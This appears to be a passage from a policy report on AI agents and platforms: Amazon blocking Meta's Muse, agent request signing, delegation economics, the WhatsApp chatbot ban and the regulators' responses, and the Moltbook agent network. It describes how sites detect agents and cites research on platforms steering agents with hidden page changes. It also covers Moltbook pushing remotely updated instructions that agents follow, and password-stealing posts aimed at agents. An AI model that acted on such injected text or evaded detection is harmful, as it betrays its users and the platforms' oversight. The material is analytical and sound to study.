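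Websites can detect an agent from its behaviour without the provider's help. They commonly check whether a request comes from a data centre, whether the browser has unusual technical features, and how the visitor clicks and scrolls. Amazon evidently recognised Muse, since it showed Muse's users a different page, but it has not explained how. It may have detected that Muse runs in a data centre, though this is a guess.

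Many large shops use such detection, and it makes mistakes. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes a test in which Muse had $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Several retailers' bot blockers stopped purchases. Muse failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, a cosmetics chain that had agreed to work with it, and bought something from Sephora instead. Ulta said its automated protections had blocked some of Muse's requests, but Meta said it was "inaccurate" that Ulta was blocking Muse. If Ulta is right, its software detected a bot but failed to recognise that the bot had permission.

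A cryptographic signature can supply that missing information. The best-known method is Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare promoted in 2025 and engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force then took up as a possible standard. The agent provider creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, its software uses the secret key to sign details such as the shop's domain name and an expiry time. The shop checks the signature with the published key. Anyone can type "Muse" into a user-agent string, but only someone with Meta's secret key could sign as Meta. A copied signature meant for Amazon would not work at Walmart, or at Amazon after it expired.

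OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare checks such signatures for websites that use its services. Amazon's cloud division also offers the method to customers who build agents. Signing is far from universal, and Amazon says Muse does not identify itself at all. The provider must sign every request, and the website must decide how to treat a verified name. A valid signature proves who sent the agent but does not guarantee that it will behave well. Signatures would also let Amazon refuse Muse more reliably, so Meta, like Perplexity, has a reason not to sign its agent's requests.

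### Security or advertising?

Platforms have legitimate reasons to restrict agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper, mentions fraud detection, privacy and server load. A shop looking for stolen accounts may watch for a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer followed by a quick purchase. A customer's own agent shops the same way, so thieves become harder to spot if many customers use agents. Agents can also add to server load, since one comparing forty toasters may open forty pages in a few seconds. Amazon did not mention server load in its three objections to Muse, which focused on disclosure and customers' data.

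Perplexity suspected that Amazon mainly wants to protect its advertising income, and SiliconANGLE (2025) raised the same possibility when Amazon sued. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for shopping agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon does not want to be just "the back end of the internet".

Amazon's own conduct partly supports the critics. Its Buy for Me agent buys goods from other companies' websites for Amazon customers. The agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is roughly what Amazon demands of Meta. But Gehan and McLaughlin, reporters at The Information, found that some small retailers objected to Amazon listing their products without asking. Amazon's record on asking first is no better than Meta's, though its complaint that Meta ignored a clear refusal is stronger because Amazon lets brands opt out.

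A company can have a commercial motive and a sound security reason at the same time. The difficulty is that Amazon alone decides whether the security reason is good enough, and it profits from saying no. (Competition law may limit such refusals, as in the dispute over WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots.)

### Why large platforms might resist every agent

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the commercial motive alone would be enough to make a platform counteract AI agents. The paper defines a superplatform as the main gateway through which people reach many other companies' goods or services, such as Google for web search or Amazon for shopping. Its owner makes money by deciding what visitors see and by learning from what they do. An agent threatens both because it can go straight to the product its user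 wants without looking at the advertisements, and its provider learns what the user asked for and bought. Merchants might eventually pay the provider for attention instead of paying the platform.

The paper considers three responses. A platform can build its own agent, but people may still prefer a general one, because Amazon's agent cannot also book a taxi to meet a flight. The platform can restrict its API or charge for it, but this does not stop agents that read the screen and click like a person. The remaining response is sabotage. The platform could add pop-ups that confuse an agent's model, or alter a page in ways that people hardly notice but that steer the agent towards a promoted product. Lin and colleagues predict such sabotage but do not endorse it.

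The argument depends on screen-using agents being hard to detect. Amazon recognised one within twelve days of its launch and blocked it openly, so Amazon had no need to sabotage it. An effective block also makes it more practical to charge for access, because the agent's provider can no longer avoid the fee by using the website.

The paper also assumes that platforms depend on attention and that agents put their users' wishes first. Amazon depends on attention less than Google does, since it also earns money when an agent buys something. Meta, which makes Muse, itself depends on advertising and discloses that a person's use of Muse can influence the ads they see. The paper cites a fall in Google's share of the search market to below 90% as evidence that agents are already drawing people away. This is weak evidence, because that share compares Google with other search engines. People who ask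 a chatbot instead would reduce the total number of searches, but not necessarily Google's share of them.

### An economic model of the right to refuse

Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether a customer may use her account through an agent. Under their narrow "delegation right," the agent acts in the customer's name and may do only what she could do herself, and she can withdraw the right at any time. The right does not permit the agent to evade security checks or collect data beyond its task.

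The model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first spends money on making the arrangement work. The user sets out her preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the site and makes it safer, and the platform maintains its systems. They bargain over the proceeds only afterward. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join.

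Suppose the shopper, the agent's provider and the shop can produce $120 together. The shopper and the shop can produce $60 without an agent, the provider and the shop can produce $30 without the shopper's effort, and nobody can produce anything alone. If the shop may refuse agents, the shopper and the provider produce nothing without it. The three can join in six orders. The provider adds nothing when it joins first (two orders) or second after the shopper (one order), $30 when it joins second after the shop (one order), and $60 when it joins last (two orders), for an average of $25.

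If the shopper gains a right to use the agent, and this lets her and the provider produce $30 without the shop's cooperation, the provider's share rises from $25 to $30, the shopper's rises from $40 to $45, and the shop's falls from $55 to $45. In general, if the shopper and the provider can produce *v* without the shop's cooperation, the right moves *v*/3 from the shop to them, split equally.

Each party decides how much to invest based on the share it expects to receive. A provider that expects a small share will spend less on its agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a right to delegate reduces it. Even with this right, however, the provider has too little reason to invest in safety, because it pays the full cost of making the agent safer but receives only a third of the benefit.

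Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A platform could refuse any agent that had not met a published standard, but it could not refuse a certified one merely because it was software. The standard would cover the user's authorization, activity logs, limits on traffic and the handling of data. In a simulation with one set of assumed values, the provider's ideal investment was 1.89, and the three arrangements produced these results:

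| Who decides | Provider's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---:|---:|
| The platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| The user if the agent is certified, otherwise the platform | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Certification performed best in 13 of 14 variations on the model, but the simulation is weak support for a policy. Zhang and Xu chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. In their model, the same spending makes an agent both more productive and safer, so a safety standard that forces the provider to spend more must also raise output. The best standard also requires more investment than the provider would choose, and Zhang and Xu acknowledge that it might need subsidies or other incentives.

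The published figures are also inconsistent. In the ideal case, subtracting the risk and investment costs from the reported output of 12.39 leaves about 6.5, but the paper reports welfare of 10.90. Recalculating welfare from the reported investments does not change the ranking of the three arrangements.

Under the proposal, Amazon could probably refuse Muse for now, because the standard would require an agent to disclose itself where this matters to the platform. If Muse began to do so and passed a security audit, Amazon would have to admit it, even if it lost advertising income as a result. Much would depend on who ran the audit. A platform knows its own systems best, but it could write a standard that only its own agent meets. Zhang and Xu find independent auditors under public oversight more attractive where the platform competes with agent providers, as Amazon does.

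### The talks of November 2026

Meanwhile, Amazon and Meta have tried to reach a private agreement. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported on November 25 that advertising and search had become key issues. The companies had held several rounds of talks, and any deal would need both chief executives' approval, according to Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access*. Amazon was worried about its advertising income, which makes up nearly 10% of its revenue. It was also concerned about the quality of Muse's product results and about losing its direct relationship with customers, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*.

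Passwords and disclosure are not among these reported issues, which suggests that money is now the harder part of the negotiation. The omission does not prove that Amazon's original objections were a pretext, since the companies may find them easier to resolve, and Amazon repeated the objection about passwords to Reuters.

Meta can offer Amazon a growing number of customers. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that over a quarter of its active users shopped with it, spending more than $200 per purchase on average. Meta can also send these customers elsewhere, since Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy are partners. *Meta Aktie* (2026), a German article about Meta's shares, reports that Walmart has let Muse search, fill carts and pay since November 24. Muse could not get past Walmart's login in the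 Reuters test, which ended four days before that date.

Amazon is under little immediate pressure to admit outside agents. Only 8% of American shoppers use agents to make purchases, according to a Salesforce report that Reuters cites. Amazon also has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. JawaPos' *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026) cites figures from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the past year. Jassy said in October that outside agents were not yet more convenient than shopping in the store directly. In November he said Amazon might admit them in return for a "fair exchange of value".

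Zuckerberg wants Muse to earn a small fee on each transaction, so Meta could share that income with Amazon, or forgo it on Amazon purchases, in return for access. Muse could also show Amazon's sponsored products. That would probably recover only part of Amazon's lost advertising income because, as AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy* (2026) observes, personalised advertisements cannot sway a bot as they sway a person. Amazon would gain more if Meta agreed to give sponsored products more weight in Muse's choices, but shoppers would then have less reason to trust the agent. In early December the companies were still talking, and Amazon was still blocking Muse.

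## WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots and the competition authorities

Meta wants Amazon to admit Meta's shopping agent, but it has shut other companies' assistants out of its own messaging service, WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the WhatsApp Business terms so that ChatGPT and similar assistants had to leave by January 15, 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. Competition authorities in several countries intervened, and the dispute came to be about how far a dominant company may choose its own rules.

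### A ban that needs no detection

The WhatsApp Business API connects a company's systems to WhatsApp, so that an airline, for example, can answer passengers in a chat. General-purpose assistants used it too, so people could add ChatGPT as a contact and message it. Smaller assistants depended on such chats. The Spanish company Elcano launched its assistant Luzia on WhatsApp and Telegram in 2023, and a Californian start-up, The Interaction Company, built its assistant Poke to work only inside messaging apps.

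The new clause, which the Italian Competition Authority (2025) reproduced in its decision, applies to "AI Providers". These include developers of language models, general-purpose assistants and "similar technologies as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". They may not use the interface to offer AI as the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", and Meta also decides what counts as primary. A restaurant can still have a language model take orders. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, OpenAI and its rivals could also keep sending certain marketing and authentication messages. The ban therefore depends on a product's purpose rather than its behaviour, and it excludes general-purpose assistants even if they have never bothered anyone.

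Meta already knew who ran each assistant, whereas Amazon had to work out which of its visitors were Muse. A company that wants to use the interface opens a business account, gives its name and accepts the terms. All of its assistant's messages then pass through that account, so Meta can stop them by withdrawing access. This form of prevention does not rely on the provider to declare its assistant, a step that the operator of a Second Life bot can skip. Meta still has to judge which accounts offer AI as their main service, but it told the Italian authority that it had found fewer than ten among about 600,000 business accounts using the interface in the EU. Detection would become a problem only if an agent operated somebody's ordinary WhatsApp account, much as Muse operates a browser.

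### The Italian order and the test for interim measures

The Italian Competition Authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It extended the case to the new terms in November and ordered Meta in December to suspend them immediately, according to its announcement *A576* (2025). The order covered only effects in Italy.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it. The authority estimated that Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger together had 60–70% of the European market for messaging apps. Under its refusal-of-access theory, Meta gave Meta AI an advantage by closing the interface and cutting rival assistants off from WhatsApp's users.

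The authority had not yet decided whether Meta had broken the law when it imposed an interim measure. An authority can make this kind of temporary order during an investigation if a preliminary examination points to an infringement and waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* cites a study in which the European Commission's investigations lasted almost four years on average. By then, people might have grown used to Meta AI and Luzia might have run out of money. Elcano told the authority that when it tried to move Luzia's WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, its monthly users fell by 50–60%. Elcano had an interest in the outcome, but the figure suggests that many people will not follow an assistant to another app.

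Both conditions can be met whether or not the provider agreed to the terms. Unconscionability, the issue in Marc Bragg's lawsuit against Linden Lab, concerns the parties to a contract, whereas a competition authority examines how a clause affects a market, including people who never signed the contract. The ban could be an abuse even if OpenAI's lawyers had read and accepted all of Meta's terms. A small messaging app could adopt the same clause without breaching Article 102, because it is not dominant.

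### Meta's defence

Meta argued that chatbots do not need WhatsApp. People can download them or open them on the web, and ChatGPT alone had 981,000 app downloads a month in Italy. OpenAI answered that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that few had moved to the app when encouraged to. Meta's argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT, which became popular long before it joined WhatsApp in December 2024, but weak for Poke, which would have to become a different product. Meta executives had also told investors that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of the company's other apps.

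Meta's other main argument was system load. It said that chatbots used the interface in a way it had not planned for, that they caused interruptions even at low levels of use, and that the problem would grow. OpenAI found this implausible. It had a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, compared with more than two billion for the whole service, and its own computers produced the answers, so WhatsApp only had to carry text. OpenAI also said it had offered to contribute staff and money, and that Meta had called the matter one of strategic priorities.

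The authority removed Meta's technical details from the published decision as confidential, so outsiders cannot check how serious the interruptions were. The small number of accounts does not show that they were minor, since one account can serve millions of people. But a company can limit load directly, for example by capping the messages an account may send per minute or charging for extra capacity. Load could justify a complete ban only if Meta explained why such limits could not work.

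Meta's earlier conduct makes that harder. It had promoted AI conversations on WhatsApp since 2022 and charged for them until November 2024. Elcano paid about $5,000 a month when Luzia was new, and its payments had passed $1 million little more than a year later. Meta then made service messages, which are a business's replies to users who have written to it, free for all businesses and expressly included AI conversations.

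### From a ban to a fee

The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, at first covering the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy. In February 2026 it sent Meta a Statement of Objections, a formal account of its preliminary case, and announced this in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026). A Meta spokesperson replied in Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals* that the Commission was wrong to treat the interface as a key distribution channel for chatbots.

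On March 4 Meta announced that it would readmit the assistants for a fee on each message. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban, and for a free assistant it could be. At a hypothetical five cents a message, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the provider $30 a month, and the provider would have no income from her to cover it. A shoe shop could easily pay the same price, since it might send only three messages before selling a $90 pair.

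On June 9 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025. The Commission gave its reasons in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026): Meta appeared to be dominant in messaging, appeared to be refusing access to infrastructure it had built for others and already opened to them, and threatened rivals at a key moment for a young market. Commissioner Ribera added in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order would last until the investigation ended, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had last used this power in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom.

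The Commission's case was easier to make because Meta had previously opened the interface. A dominant company that refuses access from the start generally commits an abuse only if rivals cannot do without it, but Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. In a February 2025 ruling on Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the requirement that access be indispensable for infrastructure that a company develops "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies that passage to WhatsApp. Even so, the lawyers Klotz and Rama, writing in the Mondaq article, expect the final decision to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp. Meta's first argument may therefore matter more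 in that decision than it has so far.

Meta said it would appeal. It called the order regulatory overreach that let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026). The Commission published the full decision in October, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure, the need for access and the fee.

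### What applies in December 2026

Meta has not withdrawn the ban. Under Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), last updated on October 15, it admits general-purpose assistants only where the law obliges it to. Whether someone can chat with ChatGPT on WhatsApp therefore depends on the country:

| Market | General-purpose assistants | Fee for each reply |
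|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, including Italy | Allowed | None since May 13, 2026 |
| Türkiye | Allowed | None |
| Brazil | Allowed | Charged since March 11, 2026 |
| Elsewhere | Banned | Not applicable |

In Brazil, where the competition authority CADE examined the same terms, providers have regained access but must pay for each message their assistants send. An answer split into three messages is therefore charged three times, while the same answer to an Italian user is free. Like the Italian and European authorities, the Turkish authority treated the terms as a possible abuse of dominance. Its interim measure ordered Meta to allow assistants on WhatsApp without making their service "practically or economically unviable".

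According to Meta's price list, the fee in Europe ended four weeks before the Commission's order. The list gives no reason. Meta may have dropped the fee hoping to avoid an order, or it may have backdated the change. Either way, the order matters because Meta could otherwise bring the fee back.

### What an authority can order

An order that lifts a ban may achieve little if the company can still set the price. Italy's authority had suspended the terms in December 2025, but Meta began charging AI providers for messages to Italian users on February 16. The Commission prevented such charges by restoring all the old terms, including free access. The Turkish order allows Meta to charge a fee, but someone then has to determine how much an AI provider can pay and still offer its assistant on WhatsApp.

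Freezing the old price suits a temporary order because the authority does not have to calculate a fair one, but it can produce odd results. Meta resumed charging businesses in general for service messages on October 1, 2026. Under Meta's published terms, a European shoe shop now pays to answer a customer's question, while OpenAI answers the same customer for free. Meta's complaint about large companies using a paid product for nothing therefore has some merit. Luzia grew while Elcano was paying for its conversations, so a moderate fee need not exclude anyone, and the Commission may find free access harder to defend as a permanent rule.

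Even free access to WhatsApp would not give rival chatbots equal treatment. Meta AI has its own icon in the app and a place in the search bar, whereas users have to add a rival as a contact. The Commission's order does not change that, but Italy's original investigation, into how Meta built its assistant into the app, could lead to a remedy.

Meta still writes and enforces the rest of the conduct code. The assistants returned under the old terms, so Meta can still act against one that sends spam or defrauds people. Its software also still limits unwanted messages. A business can send a service message only in response to a user, within 24 hours, so a readmitted assistant cannot use such messages to start conversations with strangers.

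### Does forced access weaken safety rules?

Critics of forced access can point out that a general-purpose assistant will talk about almost anything, which makes it harder to supervise than a bot that tracks parcels. If an assistant gives people dangerous advice or tricks them out of their savings, many will blame WhatsApp. Meta also faces a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it disobeys the Commission's order, or about €15 billion based on its 2024 turnover of €152 billion. Staff might hesitate to suspend a provider they suspect of fraud if the provider could complain that Meta was excluding a rival again.

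The authorities objected to the exclusion of a whole class of products, not to rules about conduct. Meta can identify every provider by its account, so it can suspend one that misbehaves without suspending the others. In the Android Auto case, the European Court of Justice also accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. Meta would have to support such a refusal with evidence, but the order does not require it to let a fraud continue while it prepares its case.

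This reply is convincing for the ban Meta adopted, because Meta defended it mainly by citing the load on its systems and its business model, and the clause did not distinguish safe assistants from dangerous ones. It is less reassuring in a borderline case, such as an assistant that criminals can manipulate but that has not yet harmed anyone. Meta would have to decide quickly on incomplete evidence, and as a competitor it could not expect the authority simply to trust its judgement. Amazon's reasons for refusing Muse are open to the same doubt, because Amazon earns income from advertising.

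Competition law might not help Meta against Amazon, however. Amazon never gave Muse access to its store, so under the European approach Meta would probably have to meet the stricter test for a first refusal, as well as prove that Amazon is dominant. Because of the difference between the two tests, a company that opens an interface to outside agents may be unable to close it later, so its lawyers' safest advice is not to open one.

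## Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents

In March 2026, while defending its restrictions on other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp, Meta bought Moltbook, a social network made for outside agents. Moltbook had opened on January 28 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. Members post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts. People may read everything but are not supposed to take part. When Meta confirmed the purchase on March 10, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) found far fewer active agents, about 185,000, behind more than four million posts.

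The Associated Press reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) that Meta hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, and did not disclose the acquisition price. In August, after the excitement of the site's first weeks had faded, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) described it as an existing platform, and Meta does not appear to have announced a closure since.

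### How an agent joins and receives its rules

Moltbook was built around OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's files and messaging apps. The owner runs it on her own computer, so usually no company like Perplexity operates the agent for her. To join Moltbook, she gives the agent a sign-up link. The agent opens a text file called skill.md, follows its instructions and registers with a single request to the server. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner also confirms the agent by email and with a post on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) calls the link to a human operator optional, so the procedure may have changed, or unconfirmed agents may have been able to take part.

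OpenClaw has a scheduler, the "heartbeat", that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. In skill.md, Moltbook asks the agent to add an instruction to that checklist to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. That file's steps include checking the feed, commenting and perhaps writing a post. A third file, rules.md, contains limits on behaviour. If Moltbook edits heartbeat.md, agents that check in on this schedule receive the new version within half an hour. Linden Lab, by contrast, publishes its bot policy on a web page that a bot's operator may never read.

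An agent also takes instructions from its owner's files, which describe its personality and habits. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that Moltbook cannot read these files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one such set of instructions, for a cautious agent called Sentinel, which is told to stay silent when uncertain and not to follow instructions embedded in other agents' posts. In its own file, Moltbook urged agents to take part because "communities need participation to thrive". An agent that receives both texts has to reconcile them, and Moltbook can observe only the resulting posts.

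### Who answers for the agent

Moltbook's rules for agents cap the number of comments, forbid some kinds of promotion, and encourage agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers. The rules for owners are in the terms of service, which Moltbook revised a few days after the purchase. According to Digital Today, which cites a Business Insider report of March 16, this latest known version gives agents no legal rights and makes users fully responsible for what their agents do. It also requires users to be at least 13 and does not guarantee that what agents write is reliable.

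An agent cannot pay damages, so it makes sense to hold its owner responsible, but Moltbook writes part of the agent's instructions. Suppose Moltbook tells agents to answer every comment on their posts, and one responds to an insult by falsely accusing a real shopkeeper of fraud. The owner was asleep and had never seen the instruction. Moltbook could argue that she installed its skill and could have removed it. The shopkeeper might reasonably reply that Moltbook shares the blame because it told the agent to respond, and Moltbook's terms with the owner don't bind him.

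### What the server enforced

Moltbook's server enforces some requirements. An agent needs a secret key, issued at registration, to post. In February 2026, Moltbook also began hiding new posts from public view until the agent solved a maths puzzle. Moltbook can also act against accounts. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts had produced about 32% of comments, and that their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

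Other rules relied at least partly on agents' compliance. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's files to identify six changes and compared activity before and after each, generally over seven days:

| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts receiving a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
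| February 8 | At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | Maths puzzle before a post becomes public; looser advice on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
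| About March 1 | New checklist, including advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, but the figures don't support such a clear division, partly because some of the "hard" constraints, including the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, were just sentences in a file. Cryptocurrency promotion posts fell by 83%, but their share of posts in the general community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that all posting there fell by about 80%. Most of the drop would therefore have happened without the ban. The week before the ban also included a surge in bulk posting. The cryptocurrency share fell to 15.1% later in February, then rose to 53.1% after the changes of February 25.

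Moltbook may not have consistently enforced its limits on new agents. After it introduced a maximum of three posts, new agents still averaged 3.57 on their first day. That average would be impossible if the server had blocked every post after the third, unless many of the agents had registered more than a day before they first posted. The average number of comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the permitted 20, so something besides the cap must have reduced commenting. The server may not have consistently applied the earlier limit of 100 comments either. The busiest account still active at the end of the study had made 58,995 posts and comments in at most 40 days, or nearly 1,500 a day, often a fraction of a second apart.

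The maths puzzle was a barrier, and it may have worked better than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest. Total posts and the share flagged as spam both rose after February 25, as they point out, but the share that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. Multiplying the pass rates by the daily totals gives about 7,300 verified posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it, so verified posts rose by 19% while total posts rose by 160%. The puzzle could slow careless scripts but could hardly keep people out, since anyone can ask a language model for the answer.

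The new checklist in March is the best evidence that text alone can change agents' behaviour. It discouraged agents from posting out of habit, and posting then fell by almost half. But it also made replying to comments on their own posts the first priority, and the share of discussions in which the original author took part barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%. Only four days of data followed the change, and activity on Moltbook was volatile anyway. By the end of the 40-day study, 93% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting. Controlled experiments can better isolate the effect of a written rule.

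### How many people, and how much they directed

Counts of the people who own Moltbook's agents differ widely. In its first days, Moltbook left its database open to the public, which let outsiders post as any agent, and it took the site offline for about 44 hours to fix this. The security company Wiz examined the data and found 1.5 million registered agents belonging to roughly 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per account. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead looked at public profiles linked to X. They found 106,916 X accounts, all but eight of which controlled a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

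These findings are compatible if a few owners registered huge numbers of agents that never posted or never had a public link to X. But the conclusion about bot farms is too strong, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the accounts linked to agents had neither a profile picture nor a description. Some of these blank accounts presumably belong to ordinary people who signed up only to confirm an agent. Either way, Moltbook could learn little from them about whom to hold responsible under its terms.

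People can also direct an agent after it has joined. Sharma, in *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*, relays MIT Technology Review's finding that humans wrote some of the most dramatic posts, including a widely shared one about bots wanting private spaces away from people. Li tried to measure human direction across the whole site. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner prompts it should post whenever she feels like it. Li therefore calculated a coefficient of variation for each agent:

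coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

An agent whose gaps average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The shutdown offered a check on the method, because Moltbook had reset every agent's key and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% had irregular timing, a much higher share than among agents generally, as one would expect if irregular agents have attentive owners.

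But an agent can post irregularly without a person's involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents they examined were irregular because they acted as a script does, in rapid bursts followed by pauses, often with less than a second between actions. Moltbook's change to the heartbeat on February 5 could also have distorted Li's measure. An agent that posted every four hours for six days and then every half hour for another six would score about 1.2, so Li would classify it as human-influenced even though it had followed its schedule exactly.

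Li's figures are therefore stronger evidence that few agents acted on a regular schedule than that people directed most of them. Li's tracing of individual stories is more convincing. None of the six viral phenomena examined, which included an invented religion and hostility towards humans, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

### How much of the content was harmful

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days. A language model first separated harmless posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into three categories. It labelled 3.7% of all posts toxic, meaning openly hostile or demeaning, and 12.9% manipulative, which covers flattery, appeals to fear and false authority. It labelled another 1.5% malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords. Including a few posts that received no category, 18.3% of all posts were not classed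 as harmless.

Experts checked about 400 posts and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, which makes up about 70% of the total. A post announcing the end of human rule, for example, may be an attempt to manipulate readers or just fiction. The model was more reliable on the toxic and malicious categories, which together account for only about 5%. Even the 1.5% is serious, however, because it amounts to more than 3,000 posts on a network whose members may have access to their owners' files.

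Zerhoudi and colleagues found a higher total, 27.6%, in a larger sample of 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments. They started with 44,376 posts that two people had labelled. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and gave every new item the label of the closest group of labelled examples. This method needs little enough computing to handle millions of comments, but it can confuse a warning about a scam with the scam itself, because both concern the same subject. The ten most prolific accounts produced a fifth of the harmful items, which Moltbook could have removed by suspending those accounts.

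Both studies took their categories from general research on harmful speech rather than from Moltbook's rules, so they did not directly measure rule-breaking. They may count a manipulative post that breaks no rule and miss a harmless cryptocurrency advertisement that does break one. The totals also don't mean that agents are ruder than people. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured less toxicity on Moltbook than in human discussions, which is consistent with the low shares of open hostility in both studies.

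### Did agents correct one another?

If agents police each other, a platform needs fewer barriers and fewer staff. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found some signs of this in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They searched the posts for words that urge action, such as "run", "should" and "how to", and found them in 18.4%. This figure is close to 10a Labs' total but measures something else, since most advice is harmless. They then searched the comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Replies to posts that urged action were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts.

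*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and actively enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. The 6.7 million comments in their data received only 1,084 downvotes, and the ten authors with the most harmful items received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A program trained to recognise arguments classified just 0.01% of replies as disagreeing with what they answered.

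Part of this conflict is about what counts as enforcement. A comment that calls a command unsafe is a correction, and other agents that read it may avoid the command. But it is a weak sanction if its target loses nothing, and on Moltbook the target often showed no sign of having noticed. 91.4% of authors never commented in the discussions they had started. Some of the warnings that Manik and Wang's keyword method found may also just reflect the topic, because posts about software naturally contain words like "run" and replies about software contain words like "unsafe".

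The agents' restraint may come more from their training than from any community norm. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts attracted more replies than other posts, but that most of those replies were neutral. Language models trained to be polite might respond that way anywhere. Their neutral replies keep quarrels short, but agents also answer scammers politely.

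### Is Moltbook a society?

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, define an AI agent society by four properties: its members pursue their own or their users' objectives, even when these conflict with other members' objectives; they are subject to rules imposed by the platform or system that hosts them; they make their own decisions; and there are many of them, whose interactions are sustained and change over time. A society must have all four properties, and Lee and colleagues think no existing system does.

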